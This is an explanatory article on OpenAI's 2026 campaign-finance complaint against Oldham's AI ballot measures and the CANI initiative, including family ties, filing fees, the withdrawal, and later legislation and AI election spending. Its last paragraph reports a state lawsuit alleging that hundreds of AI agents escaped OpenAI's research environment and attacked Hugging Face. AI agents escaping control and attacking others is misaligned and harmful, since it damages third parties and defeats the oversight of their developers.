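OpenAI reportedly claimed that the measures targeted its corporate structure, that Oldham had undisclosed ties to its rivals and critics, and that CANI had concealed contributions. Only the last of these, if true, would be a campaign finance violation in itself.

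### Why OpenAI wanted the backers named

OpenAI had good reasons to ask who was behind the measures. Under the Public Benefit measure, the state could have fined a company up to a year's revenue and refused it permission to expand its systems. Voters can learn from the official summary what an initiative would do, but not who is behind it. Few people will read a 28-page text, and many would judge it differently if they learned a competitor had paid for it.

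A hidden backer could also benefit without winning an election. For a few thousand dollars, a company could have an individual file a measure damaging to a rival, let the rival worry about it for months, and then offer to have it withdrawn in exchange for a concession. No one would have to file a campaign report if the spending stayed below the reporting thresholds.

The industry had the money to fund a campaign secretly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI companies (including OpenAI and Anthropic), executives and investors had given to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Some of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to groups that do not disclose their donors. The figure is not evidence about Oldham, and much of the money came from OpenAI's side of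 the industry, but it makes it quite plausible that a rival would secretly fund a campaign.

A complaint made before anyone had collected many signatures stood a better chance of producing useful disclosure, because disclosure after the election would not have helped voters. In early 2026, for example, the California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) fined a donor and a company $15,000 over a $500,000 contribution that the donor had made in the company's name to the 2021 campaign to recall Governor Newsom, according to the agency's *First Quarter Update 2026* (2026). The fine came more than four years after the vote and equalled 3 percent of the contribution.

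OpenAI had no power to demand bank records from Oldham, whereas the FPPC can investigate. OpenAI did not have to prove its suspicions before asking for an investigation, but it did need some sign of a payment, since the agency had rejected its 2025 complaint for insufficient evidence.

### Whether the measures targeted OpenAI

The text of the AI Safety Commission measure gives this claim little support. The version that Oldham submitted in January covers companies regardless of their legal form, and Google, Meta and Anthropic would very probably have met its criteria along with OpenAI.

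OpenAI might still have been suspicious of one part of the measure, which Oldham intended to let companies with better safeguards move ahead while ensuring that "laggards do not outpace leaders". Anthropic presents itself as an especially safety-conscious developer, so it could have expected to benefit. But certification depended on all five categories of harm, and Anthropic did not obviously lead in all of them. According to Ballotpedia's summary, the December version relied on licences, which would have given a safety-conscious company less of an advantage.

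OpenAI had a better argument about the Public Benefit measure, which covered only nonprofits and public benefit corporations. Oldham filed the measure about five weeks after OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. It would have required companies to explain how they would serve humanity, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's mission.

Anthropic, however, had the same corporate form and a similar stated purpose. While defending its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI told Fortune that its business would be a public benefit corporation "similar to several other AI labs like Anthropic", except that the others did not support a nonprofit. That exception helps OpenAI's case, because the measure also applied to nonprofits and might have regulated both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, while Anthropic had only one body to regulate. The measure could therefore have burdened OpenAI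 more without being aimed at it alone.

The uncertainty over which state's corporations the measure covered does not change this, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. The measure's minimum for spending on computing could change it, but the California Legislative Analyst's Office does not give the figure. A minimum above Anthropic's spending and below OpenAI's would be strong evidence that Oldham had OpenAI in mind. The definitions in the measure's full text would show whether the minimum fell in that range, though drafts and correspondence would be better evidence of what Oldham intended.

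The Legislative Analyst's Office described the CANI measure as applying to research charities that converted or transferred significant assets, and to the companies that received those assets. OpenAI met that description, but Anthropic did not.

CANI's design would have better suited a rival that wanted to hold back only OpenAI. If Anthropic had been behind the Public Benefit measure, it would have been proposing to pay 1 to 2 percent of its own California revenue every year and to ask a commission for permission to expand. This makes Anthropic a less likely author than the family connection alone might suggest, but it doesn't rule Anthropic out, because companies sometimes accept rules that hurt a competitor more.

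Oldham told Politico that his measures were about AI companies generally. He said his main fear was that "a big world of AI is a big world of zero accountability".

The Political Reform Act does not restrict whom people may campaign against, so even a measure written expressly to hurt OpenAI would not have violated it. OpenAI had itself filed a measure in December with a clause that could have voided a named competing initiative. California's constitution does bar initiatives that name or identify a private corporation to perform a function or to have a power or duty, but a company would bring a challenge under that rule to court, not to the FPPC. A measure's target could matter to the FPPC only as a clue to who might have paid for it.

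### The stepsister at Anthropic

Oldham's stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. Oldham did not dispute this, but told Politico that the two had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier. He called her job there "just a pure coincidence". Anthropic denied any association with the measures and said it opposed them. It also rejected "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees".

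The link is weaker evidence than it sounds because of how OpenAI found it. OpenAI started with Oldham's name and looked into who he was, and it would presumably have been just as interested in a brother at Google, a former colleague at xAI or a friend at Meta. The chance that such a search finds some connection to a rival or critic of OpenAI is much larger than the small chance that a particular person has a stepsister at Anthropic. It is larger still for someone like Oldham, who grew up in the East Bay, near both companies' headquarters.

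Her seniority makes the connection a little more suggestive, since senior staff are more likely to know about a company's political plans. But the public evidence does not show that she knew about the measures before he filed them. A conversation or unpaid comments on a draft would not have been a reportable contribution, though Anthropic might have made one if it had paid her or anyone else to work on the text.

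Messages between the two of them about the measures would show whether she was involved. To prove a violation by Anthropic, the FPPC would need evidence of a payment, such as a transfer to Oldham or an invoice from someone who had drafted the text for him. The word "undisclosed" adds little to OpenAI's claim, because the filing rules did not require Oldham to list his relatives or their employers. OpenAI also had not disclosed its role when its lawyer filed the chatbot measure four days after Oldham's filings.

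### Guy Ravine and the "Open AI" trademark

The other personal link was through Oldham's mother, whom SFist describes as a friend of, and past investor in, Guy Ravine, a technology entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case to OpenAI.

Ravine bought the web address open.ai in March 2015, intending to build tools to help people collaborate on AI. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its founding, he applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark. The US Patent and Trademark Office turned him down because he had not shown he was using the name in commerce. He then submitted a picture of Hub, a message board on his site. The office decided that the name merely described his services, but in 2017 it let him put the name on its Supplemental Register, a secondary list that gives weaker protection.

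For some years Ravine's address, open.ai, redirected visitors to OpenAI's website. According to OpenAI's (2025) motion for judgment, its chief executive asked him in February 2022 whether he would sell the address. Ravine replied that Tesla's domain and trademark had sold for $11 million and that OpenAI might become larger than Tesla. Instead of a sale price, he suggested a donation to an academic project. They did not reach an agreement. That November, several months after OpenAI released its DALL·E 2 image generator, Ravine began offering his own image generator at open.ai. OpenAI sued him in August 2023.

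In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for OpenAI on every claim (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*). She found that Ravine had knowingly misled the trademark office, because Hub did not exist when he applied and its 40 comments came from his own employee. She also found that the public associated the name with OpenAI by November 2022. She cancelled his registration and permanently barred him from using "Open AI" for AI products. Ravine had countersued, arguing that he was the company's true founder, and the case was heading to an appeals court, according to the Daily Journal.

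Ravine therefore had a serious grievance against OpenAI four months before Oldham filed. OpenAI told the court that after the launch of ChatGPT he had emailed Google, Meta and Amazon to propose an alliance that would "get OpenAI scrambling" and force it to change its name. None of them agreed. The quotation comes from an exhibit that OpenAI chose, and the judge's ruling did not depend on it. But if OpenAI's account is right, Ravine had already looked for allies against the company and might well have been glad to help with a ballot measure.

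Oldham said he had met Ravine a few times about ten years earlier. Ravine also denied any involvement. The court order does not mention Oldham, but in a footnote Gonzalez Rogers describes one of the witnesses Ravine relied on as a friend who had often hosted him and had invested in another of his companies. That fits the press description of Oldham's mother. If she was the witness, she was a close friend of Ravine's and had helped him in the lawsuit much more recently than Oldham says he last met Ravine. The witness's investment was not in the lawsuit, which the judge said someone else was funding.

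For OpenAI's suspicion to be correct, Ravine would also have had to decide on a ballot measure, reach Oldham directly or through his mother, and then supply the text or the money. There is no public evidence that he did any of this. Neither measure's official summary mentions trademarks or company names, so the measures offered Ravine no obvious way to recover what he had lost, though he might have welcomed heavier regulation of OpenAI for its own sake. The best evidence either way would be emails among the three of them in late 2025 and bank records showing who paid Oldham's filing fees.

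### The same-day filing and the matching letters

OpenAI also questioned whether Oldham was connected to CANI, because he had filed on the same day as Poornima Ramarao. Oldham said he had never heard of the group. Ballotpedia (2025) described Ramarao's initiative and both of his in one article on 11 December, so he could easily have heard of CANI's measure, but he may not have learned or remembered which organisation was behind it.

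The similar covering letters for the January amendments are a more interesting coincidence than the filing date. Ramarao and Oldham both dated their letters 5 January 2026 and marked them for hand delivery to the same official. In almost identical wording, both cite the same section of the Elections Code, submit "timely amendments", and approve the new text "as the proponent of the Initiative". It is very unlikely that they wrote these letters independently and from scratch.

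They may, however, have copied the same template. Ramarao's letter switches from "we" to "I" partway through, as if someone had adapted a standard form without making the pronouns match. A lawyer, a first-time proponent or a chatbot could have imitated earlier letters, which the state posts online. The shared date is also unremarkable, because it was about the last day either proponent could make changes.

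Anyone could test this without the FPPC's powers by comparing the two letters with amendment letters from unrelated campaigns. If those letters contain the same sentences, the match is almost no evidence for OpenAI's suspicion. If only these two letters share them, somebody probably passed a draft from one proponent to the other, and the evidence for OpenAI's suspicion would be much stronger. The Attorney General's office may also have a record of who delivered each letter.

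Oldham told Politico that he wrote the measures without help from lawyers, consultants or other professionals and used chatbots for the legal details. The text borrows its limits from the Supreme Court's property cases, but by late 2025 chatbots could help an amateur like Oldham, a former boat-charter worker with no political experience, produce such a text. Its polish therefore does not show that a lawyer wrote it. His chat histories, if he kept them, would be good evidence of how the text developed.

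Even proven cooperation between Oldham and CANI would not necessarily have broken the law. Campaigns may share ideas, forms and legal arguments. The rules become relevant when one campaign spends money in coordination with another. In a recent advice letter, the California Fair Political Practices Commission concluded that two committees that supported the same measure and shared a principal officer each had to report their spending on communications as a contribution to the other. Oldham and Ramarao had separate measures and no known officer in common, and neither is known to have spent money on the other's campaign.

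### Whether anyone had to register a committee

Finally, OpenAI claimed that CANI had failed to report likely contributions. Nobody had registered a campaign committee for the CANI measure or for either of Oldham's. Failing to register would be a violation only if someone had passed one of the Political Reform Act's thresholds, most likely the one for receiving $2,000 in contributions.

The state's filing fee is also $2,000, so it matters a great deal who paid it.

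| What happened | Probable effect under the three triggers |
|---|---|
| A proponent paid the fee with their own money | No committee, because nobody else contributed and a fee is not a communication to voters |
| Someone else paid one fee for the proponent | A committee, because the proponent received exactly $2,000 |
| A donor paid a lawyer to write the text | A committee once the bill reached $2,000 |
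| A friend helped with the text in unpaid time | No committee |
| A campaign asked for donations and received none | No committee |

Oldham owed $4,000 for his two measures. If he paid it himself and used chatbots instead of lawyers, he probably had nothing to report. Many people who care strongly about an issue could afford that much, so he may have spent it himself even though he told Politico that he never intended a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness. Nobody has publicly identified another payer. The state's payment records might show whose money it was, and they would be much easier to check than the rest of OpenAI's suspicions about him.

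CANI is a different matter. It had hired a spokesperson and sponsored a bill in 2025, and its initiative had a campaign website and the support of a law firm. Ramarao's amended text ran to 52 pages. Suppose that a lawyer worked on it at an invented rate of $500 an hour and that someone other than Ramarao paid. The bill would reach the threshold after

$2,000 ÷ $500 = 4 hours.

A lawyer could hardly write a 52-page statute in four hours. OpenAI could therefore reasonably infer that the drafting was worth more than $2,000, without finding a link to Musk or anyone else. But it could not tell from the text whether anyone had paid for the work. Ramarao or volunteers might have written much of it, and she might have paid a lawyer herself. If a law firm worked for free, the effect would depend on whether the firm paid its staff for that time.

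CANI's open letter asked Musk and other rich people for money, but Ballotpedia does not report that any of them gave. If CANI had begun raising the millions that a signature drive costs, it would have passed the reporting threshold almost at once. The absence of a committee could mean that CANI had raised almost nothing for the measure, or had raised money and failed to report it.

CANI might also have had a defence based on timing. The thresholds apply to each calendar year separately, so a donor who gave $1,500 in December and $1,500 in January would not have triggered registration in either year. CANI could also have argued that a proposal becomes a "measure" under the Act only when its proponents begin circulating petitions, and that earlier costs need not be reported until then. The state had cleared CANI's initiative on 4 February, 19 days before the complaint. If CANI had not yet circulated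 a petition, it might not have owed a report.

CANI's invoices, its agreement with the law firm and the receipt for Ramarao's filing fee would show whether CANI had passed the threshold. Proof of a violation might still not have revealed who had given money to CANI, which was what OpenAI most wanted to know. If CANI had paid the bills from its general funds, a report from Ramarao's campaign might have named only CANI as the donor, and the FPPC would have had to look further to identify CANI's own donors.

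The fine would probably have been small as well. In the first quarter of 2026, the California Fair Political Practices Commission fined a committee in Redding $473 for several late or missing filings, including its failure to update its registration. The names of CANI's donors would have mattered much more to OpenAI, given its size, than any fine the group might have paid.

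## The withdrawal and what followed

Oldham withdrew both measures on Tuesday 24 February 2026, about a day after OpenAI complained, according to SFist's summary of his Politico interview. Ballotpedia gives the date as 26 February. On that day Hackeling, the state's initiative coordinator, notified county election officials that Oldham had withdrawn the Public Benefit measure (Hackeling, 2026, *Initiative*), and sent a second notice about the AI Safety Commission measure. Ballotpedia bases its timeline on the Secretary of State's records, so it presumably used the date of these notices. The withdrawals took legal effect when the Secretary of State received them, probably on 24, 25 or 26 February.

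Neither notice gives a reason. Oldham withdrew formally after 20 of his 180 days, which let OpenAI, the FPPC and reporters know at once that he had given up. If he had instead collected no signatures, both measures would have lapsed in early August.

### Oldham's account of the pressure

Oldham blamed threats and intimidation, "primarily" from OpenAI. He told Politico that he had expected people to like his idea or ignore it. Instead, people in the field sent him many questions about his lack of political experience, and OpenAI looked into his background. He called himself a "nobody" and said he had been naive. He wanted no more "negative consequences", but SFist does not report what the earlier ones were. By then, the press had reported his family's ties to Anthropic and Guy Ravine.

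The evidence for his account is uneven.

| Conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI looked into Oldham's identity and family | Press reports, and Oldham does not dispute the family ties |
| OpenAI asked the FPPC to investigate him | Press reports of the complaint |
| Someone told the press about the complaint | The coverage itself, but the source is unknown |
| OpenAI threatened Oldham | His own statement, without published details |
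| Other people or groups also intimidated him | The word "primarily", but he is not reported to have named anyone |

If OpenAI or its lawyers warned Oldham that something bad would happen to him unless he withdrew, he could show the email or letter, or say who called him and when. He may have meant something less specific than such a threat. A man without a lawyer could well feel intimidated on learning that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars wants the state to investigate him, even if nobody at the company contacted him.

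OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics in 2025 make Oldham's claim of intimidation more believable, because they show that the company was willing to put legal pressure on small organisations and, in Nathan Calvin's case, on an individual. But Calvin publicly described what OpenAI had demanded and how he was served, and Oldham has not given a comparable account. SFist does not report any reply from OpenAI to the claim. The lack of a reported reply is not an admission, and it is unclear whether the company contacted Oldham before it complained.

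It is also hard to know what frightened him, because the FPPC had until about 26 February to send him a copy of the complaint and he may have withdrawn before he received it. In that case he was reacting to OpenAI's inquiries, calls from reporters or news of the complaint from someone else.

A more suspicious explanation is that Oldham had a hidden backer and withdrew to avoid scrutiny. Withdrawing would have done little to hide past payments, because the FPPC could still investigate them, and he then drew more attention to himself by talking to Politico. But reporters and rivals had less reason to keep investigating once the measures were gone. He also had little to lose by withdrawing, because he had no apparent way to pay for the signature drives. An honest amateur or a front man could have withdrawn in these circumstances, so the withdrawal is weak evidence for either explanation.

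Anthropic, which opposed the measures, objected that the attention on his stepsister appeared to be a personal attack on an employee. But if a company had used an employee's relative to file an initiative, nobody could have reported it to the FPPC without identifying the employee. The objection applies more strongly to publicising her name than to mentioning her to investigators.

### Disclosure and its cost to a citizen

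OpenAI was asking the state to act on a matter that affected the company, as Oldham had done when he filed his measures. Voters have the same interest in knowing who paid for a measure whether its proponent is rich or poor. An exception for proponents without money or lawyers would also be easy to abuse, because a company that wanted to hide its role would choose such a person to file for it.

The burden of the process, however, falls mostly on the accused. In November 2022, a former public employee union leader filed an FPPC complaint alleging campaign finance violations by Govern For California, a nonprofit that tries to counter organised labour's influence in the state Capitol. The group wrote in *Vindication For GFC* that the agency had closed the matter "because the allegations have been disproven". It was glad of the result but complained about the time, energy and money it had spent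 on its defence.

CalMatters reported that the case took about two years and ended with a one-paragraph letter. Its reporter could not establish how far the investigation had gone. The case took that long even though the FPPC official who signed the letter relied on advice the agency had published in 2020, two years before the complaint. Govern For California could withstand the delay, since it had 16 chapters and had aggressively backed the rise of the Assembly's speaker. Oldham, by contrast, had worked for his family's small boat-charter business.

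The process might have been easier than he feared. He could have answered the FPPC's notice himself, and if he had paid the $4,000 in filing fees with his own money, a bank statement would have done much to settle the matter. But someone in his position may not know that, and a careless answer to a state investigator can create new problems. A cautious person would want to consult a lawyer first, and even a few hours of advice might cost as much as one of the filing fees.

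OpenAI faced much less risk. A person who swears to a complaint can be prosecuted for lying, but not for reporting an honest suspicion that turns out to be wrong. A large company can therefore complain on thin evidence with little risk, while the person it accuses may lose less by giving up than by fighting the complaint and winning. This is true even if the company only wants disclosure and does not intend to frighten anyone.

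People are likely to disagree about how much evidence a company should have before it complains about an individual. A family tie and a shared filing date might justify asking Oldham who had paid for the measures. OpenAI had taken that step with CANI in 2025, when Ann O'Leary wrote to ask about its funding before the company complained. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI first asked Oldham the same question. Its complaint is easier to justify if it asked and he refused to answer than if it went straight to the regulator without trying the simplest way to find out.

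The FPPC can investigate a complaint without press coverage, and a complainant who goes to reporters early removes the brief protection of the agency's two-day wait. It is unclear whether OpenAI did this, but the public learned about Oldham's relatives before the FPPC had announced any view of the evidence.

Oldham's withdrawal probably did not deprive Californians of a law, because he had no money to put either measure on the ballot. The greater harm may be that the complaint deters people who would have filed initiatives later, though nobody can count the initiatives that people decide against filing. A complaint to the FPPC would hardly have stopped OpenAI or Common Sense Media, which could file rival measures through experienced lawyers and negotiate over them. If fear of complaints discourages mainly amateurs, organised interests will have even more control over which initiatives reach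 voters.

### The complaint after the withdrawal

OpenAI's complaint has no known outcome as of early December 2026. Searches of the FPPC's published letters found no closure letter to Oldham or CANI about it, though the agency's online case portal may show more. The FPPC may still be investigating, or it may have rejected the complaint without opening a case.

The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Executive Staff Reports* (2026) show that its Enforcement Division received 99 sworn complaints in January and February, presumably including OpenAI's. About 40 sworn complaints needed longer than the usual 14 days for a first response, generally because the accused had asked for more time. Over the same two months, the division opened 182 cases and rejected 143 complaints and referrals. Those figures include many routine referrals about late paperwork, so they may be a poor guide to the chance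 that the division opened a case on a contested complaint like OpenAI's.

The division had about 949 unresolved cases when it reported in March. It had closed 1,268 in 2025, and at that rate it would need

949 ÷ 1,268 ≈ 0.75 years,

or about nine months, to work through them all if no new ones arrived. Difficult cases take much longer. At the end of 2025 the division still had 513 cases from 2024 or earlier, including 30 from 2021.

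The agency can take a long time to resolve a simple allegation. Fair Political Practices Commission's *No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2022-00268; Jill Galvez* (2026) closed a case for lack of evidence in July 2026. The case, numbered in 2022, was about missing disclaimers on emails. In another case, about campaign reports for the November 2024 election, the agency finished its review almost 18 months after the vote. Fair Political Practices Commission's *No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2024-01077; Carl (Carlton) Loeber* (2026) records that Loeber had qualified as a committee and owed a filing. The agency therefore sometimes closes a case without action even when it finds that someone had a duty to report.

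Oldham's withdrawal in February would not have erased an earlier violation. If a donor had paid one of his filing fees in December 2025, any duty to register that the payment created would have remained. Some duties do depend on whether a campaign reaches the ballot. The Fair Political Practices Commission dropped an allegation that a man had missed a pre-election report, on the ground that he was not on the ballot (*No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2026-00356; Joseph Ekman*, 2026). The duty to register does not depend on reaching the ballot, although Oldham could have raised the same timing defence as CANI.

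The withdrawal gave the FPPC reasons to treat the matter as a low priority. Voters no longer needed to know who backed Oldham's measures, and the only known expense was $4,000. Staff had hundreds of other cases and might reasonably have spent their time on those. These reasons did not apply to CANI at first, because it could still collect signatures for its measure until August.

OpenAI had asked for the backers' names, but no public finding has included any. Oldham's quick withdrawal may have hindered disclosure, if that was OpenAI's aim. If OpenAI wanted to stop the measures, it succeeded within days, at least with Oldham's.

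### How the other initiatives ended

None of the three remaining AI initiatives qualified for the ballot. On 7 July Hackeling notified the counties that James Steyer's child-safety measure had failed because its supporters had not filed enough signatures. According to two later notices from Hackeling, the CANI measure failed for the same reason on 14 August, and the measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had merged in January failed on 21 August. Each notice came within two weeks of the end of its measure's 180-day signature period. The notices do not give the number of signatures the counties received, which could have been zero.

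The backers of both child-safety measures had abandoned them by mid-February, so the notices were a formality. Unlike Oldham, the proponents let the time run out.

CANI's failure is more direct evidence about OpenAI's suspicions, because it makes a committed billionaire backer less likely. If Musk or another of the rich people whom the group had publicly asked for money had secretly backed the measure and wanted it to pass, he could easily have paid for the signatures. A donor could still have paid for the drafting and then lost interest, or stopped funding the measure after OpenAI's complaint to keep his name from coming out.

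Much of the merged child-safety measure became law through the Legislature. On 31 August O'Leary (2026), by then OpenAI's vice president for global policy, announced in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that the company backed Senate Bill 1119. She described the bill as building partly on OpenAI's work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Both texts include age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. O'Leary also praised the role of Senator Steve Padilla, who in the winter had accused OpenAI of using its original initiative to hijack his earlier chatbot law.

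Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be legally liable. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips.

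With the change from initiative to bill, OpenAI avoided a campaign to which it had planned to contribute at least $10 million, but it lost the two-thirds rule that would have protected its initiative from later changes. Child-safety advocates who had objected to OpenAI writing its own rules could now argue over those rules in ordinary hearings.

### Election spending and the state's lawsuit

By late June, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Groups that favour lighter regulation, such as Leading the Future, spent $22 million, and groups that want stricter safety rules, such as the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent nearly $28 million. The two sides spent $27 million on one congressional primary in Manhattan, enough for about three California signature drives.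 The safety groups spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI regulation. Obsolete reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI said that it would not donate to political committees itself, and Chris Lehane called the group "an independent thing that runs on its own". Maio, who quotes him in *The Shell Game*, finds the separation absurd. OpenAI was asking people to distinguish the company from its president, after it had treated a job held by Oldham's stepsister as grounds for an investigation. Brockman's support was at least public, which is what OpenAI had demanded of the ballot measures. Many of his employees disagreed with his politics, and Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss'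 politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI workers' donations aligned with Anthropic's side.

In mid-November 2026 Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group under existing California laws (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on its unfair competition law and its power to stop a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 such losses of control and wants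 $2,500 per violation, as well as court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, though the state may count violations in other ways. The court orders could therefore matter much more to OpenAI than the money. They might give the state some of the control over dangerous development that Oldham had wanted for his commissions, but only over one company and only after Bonta had proved his case.
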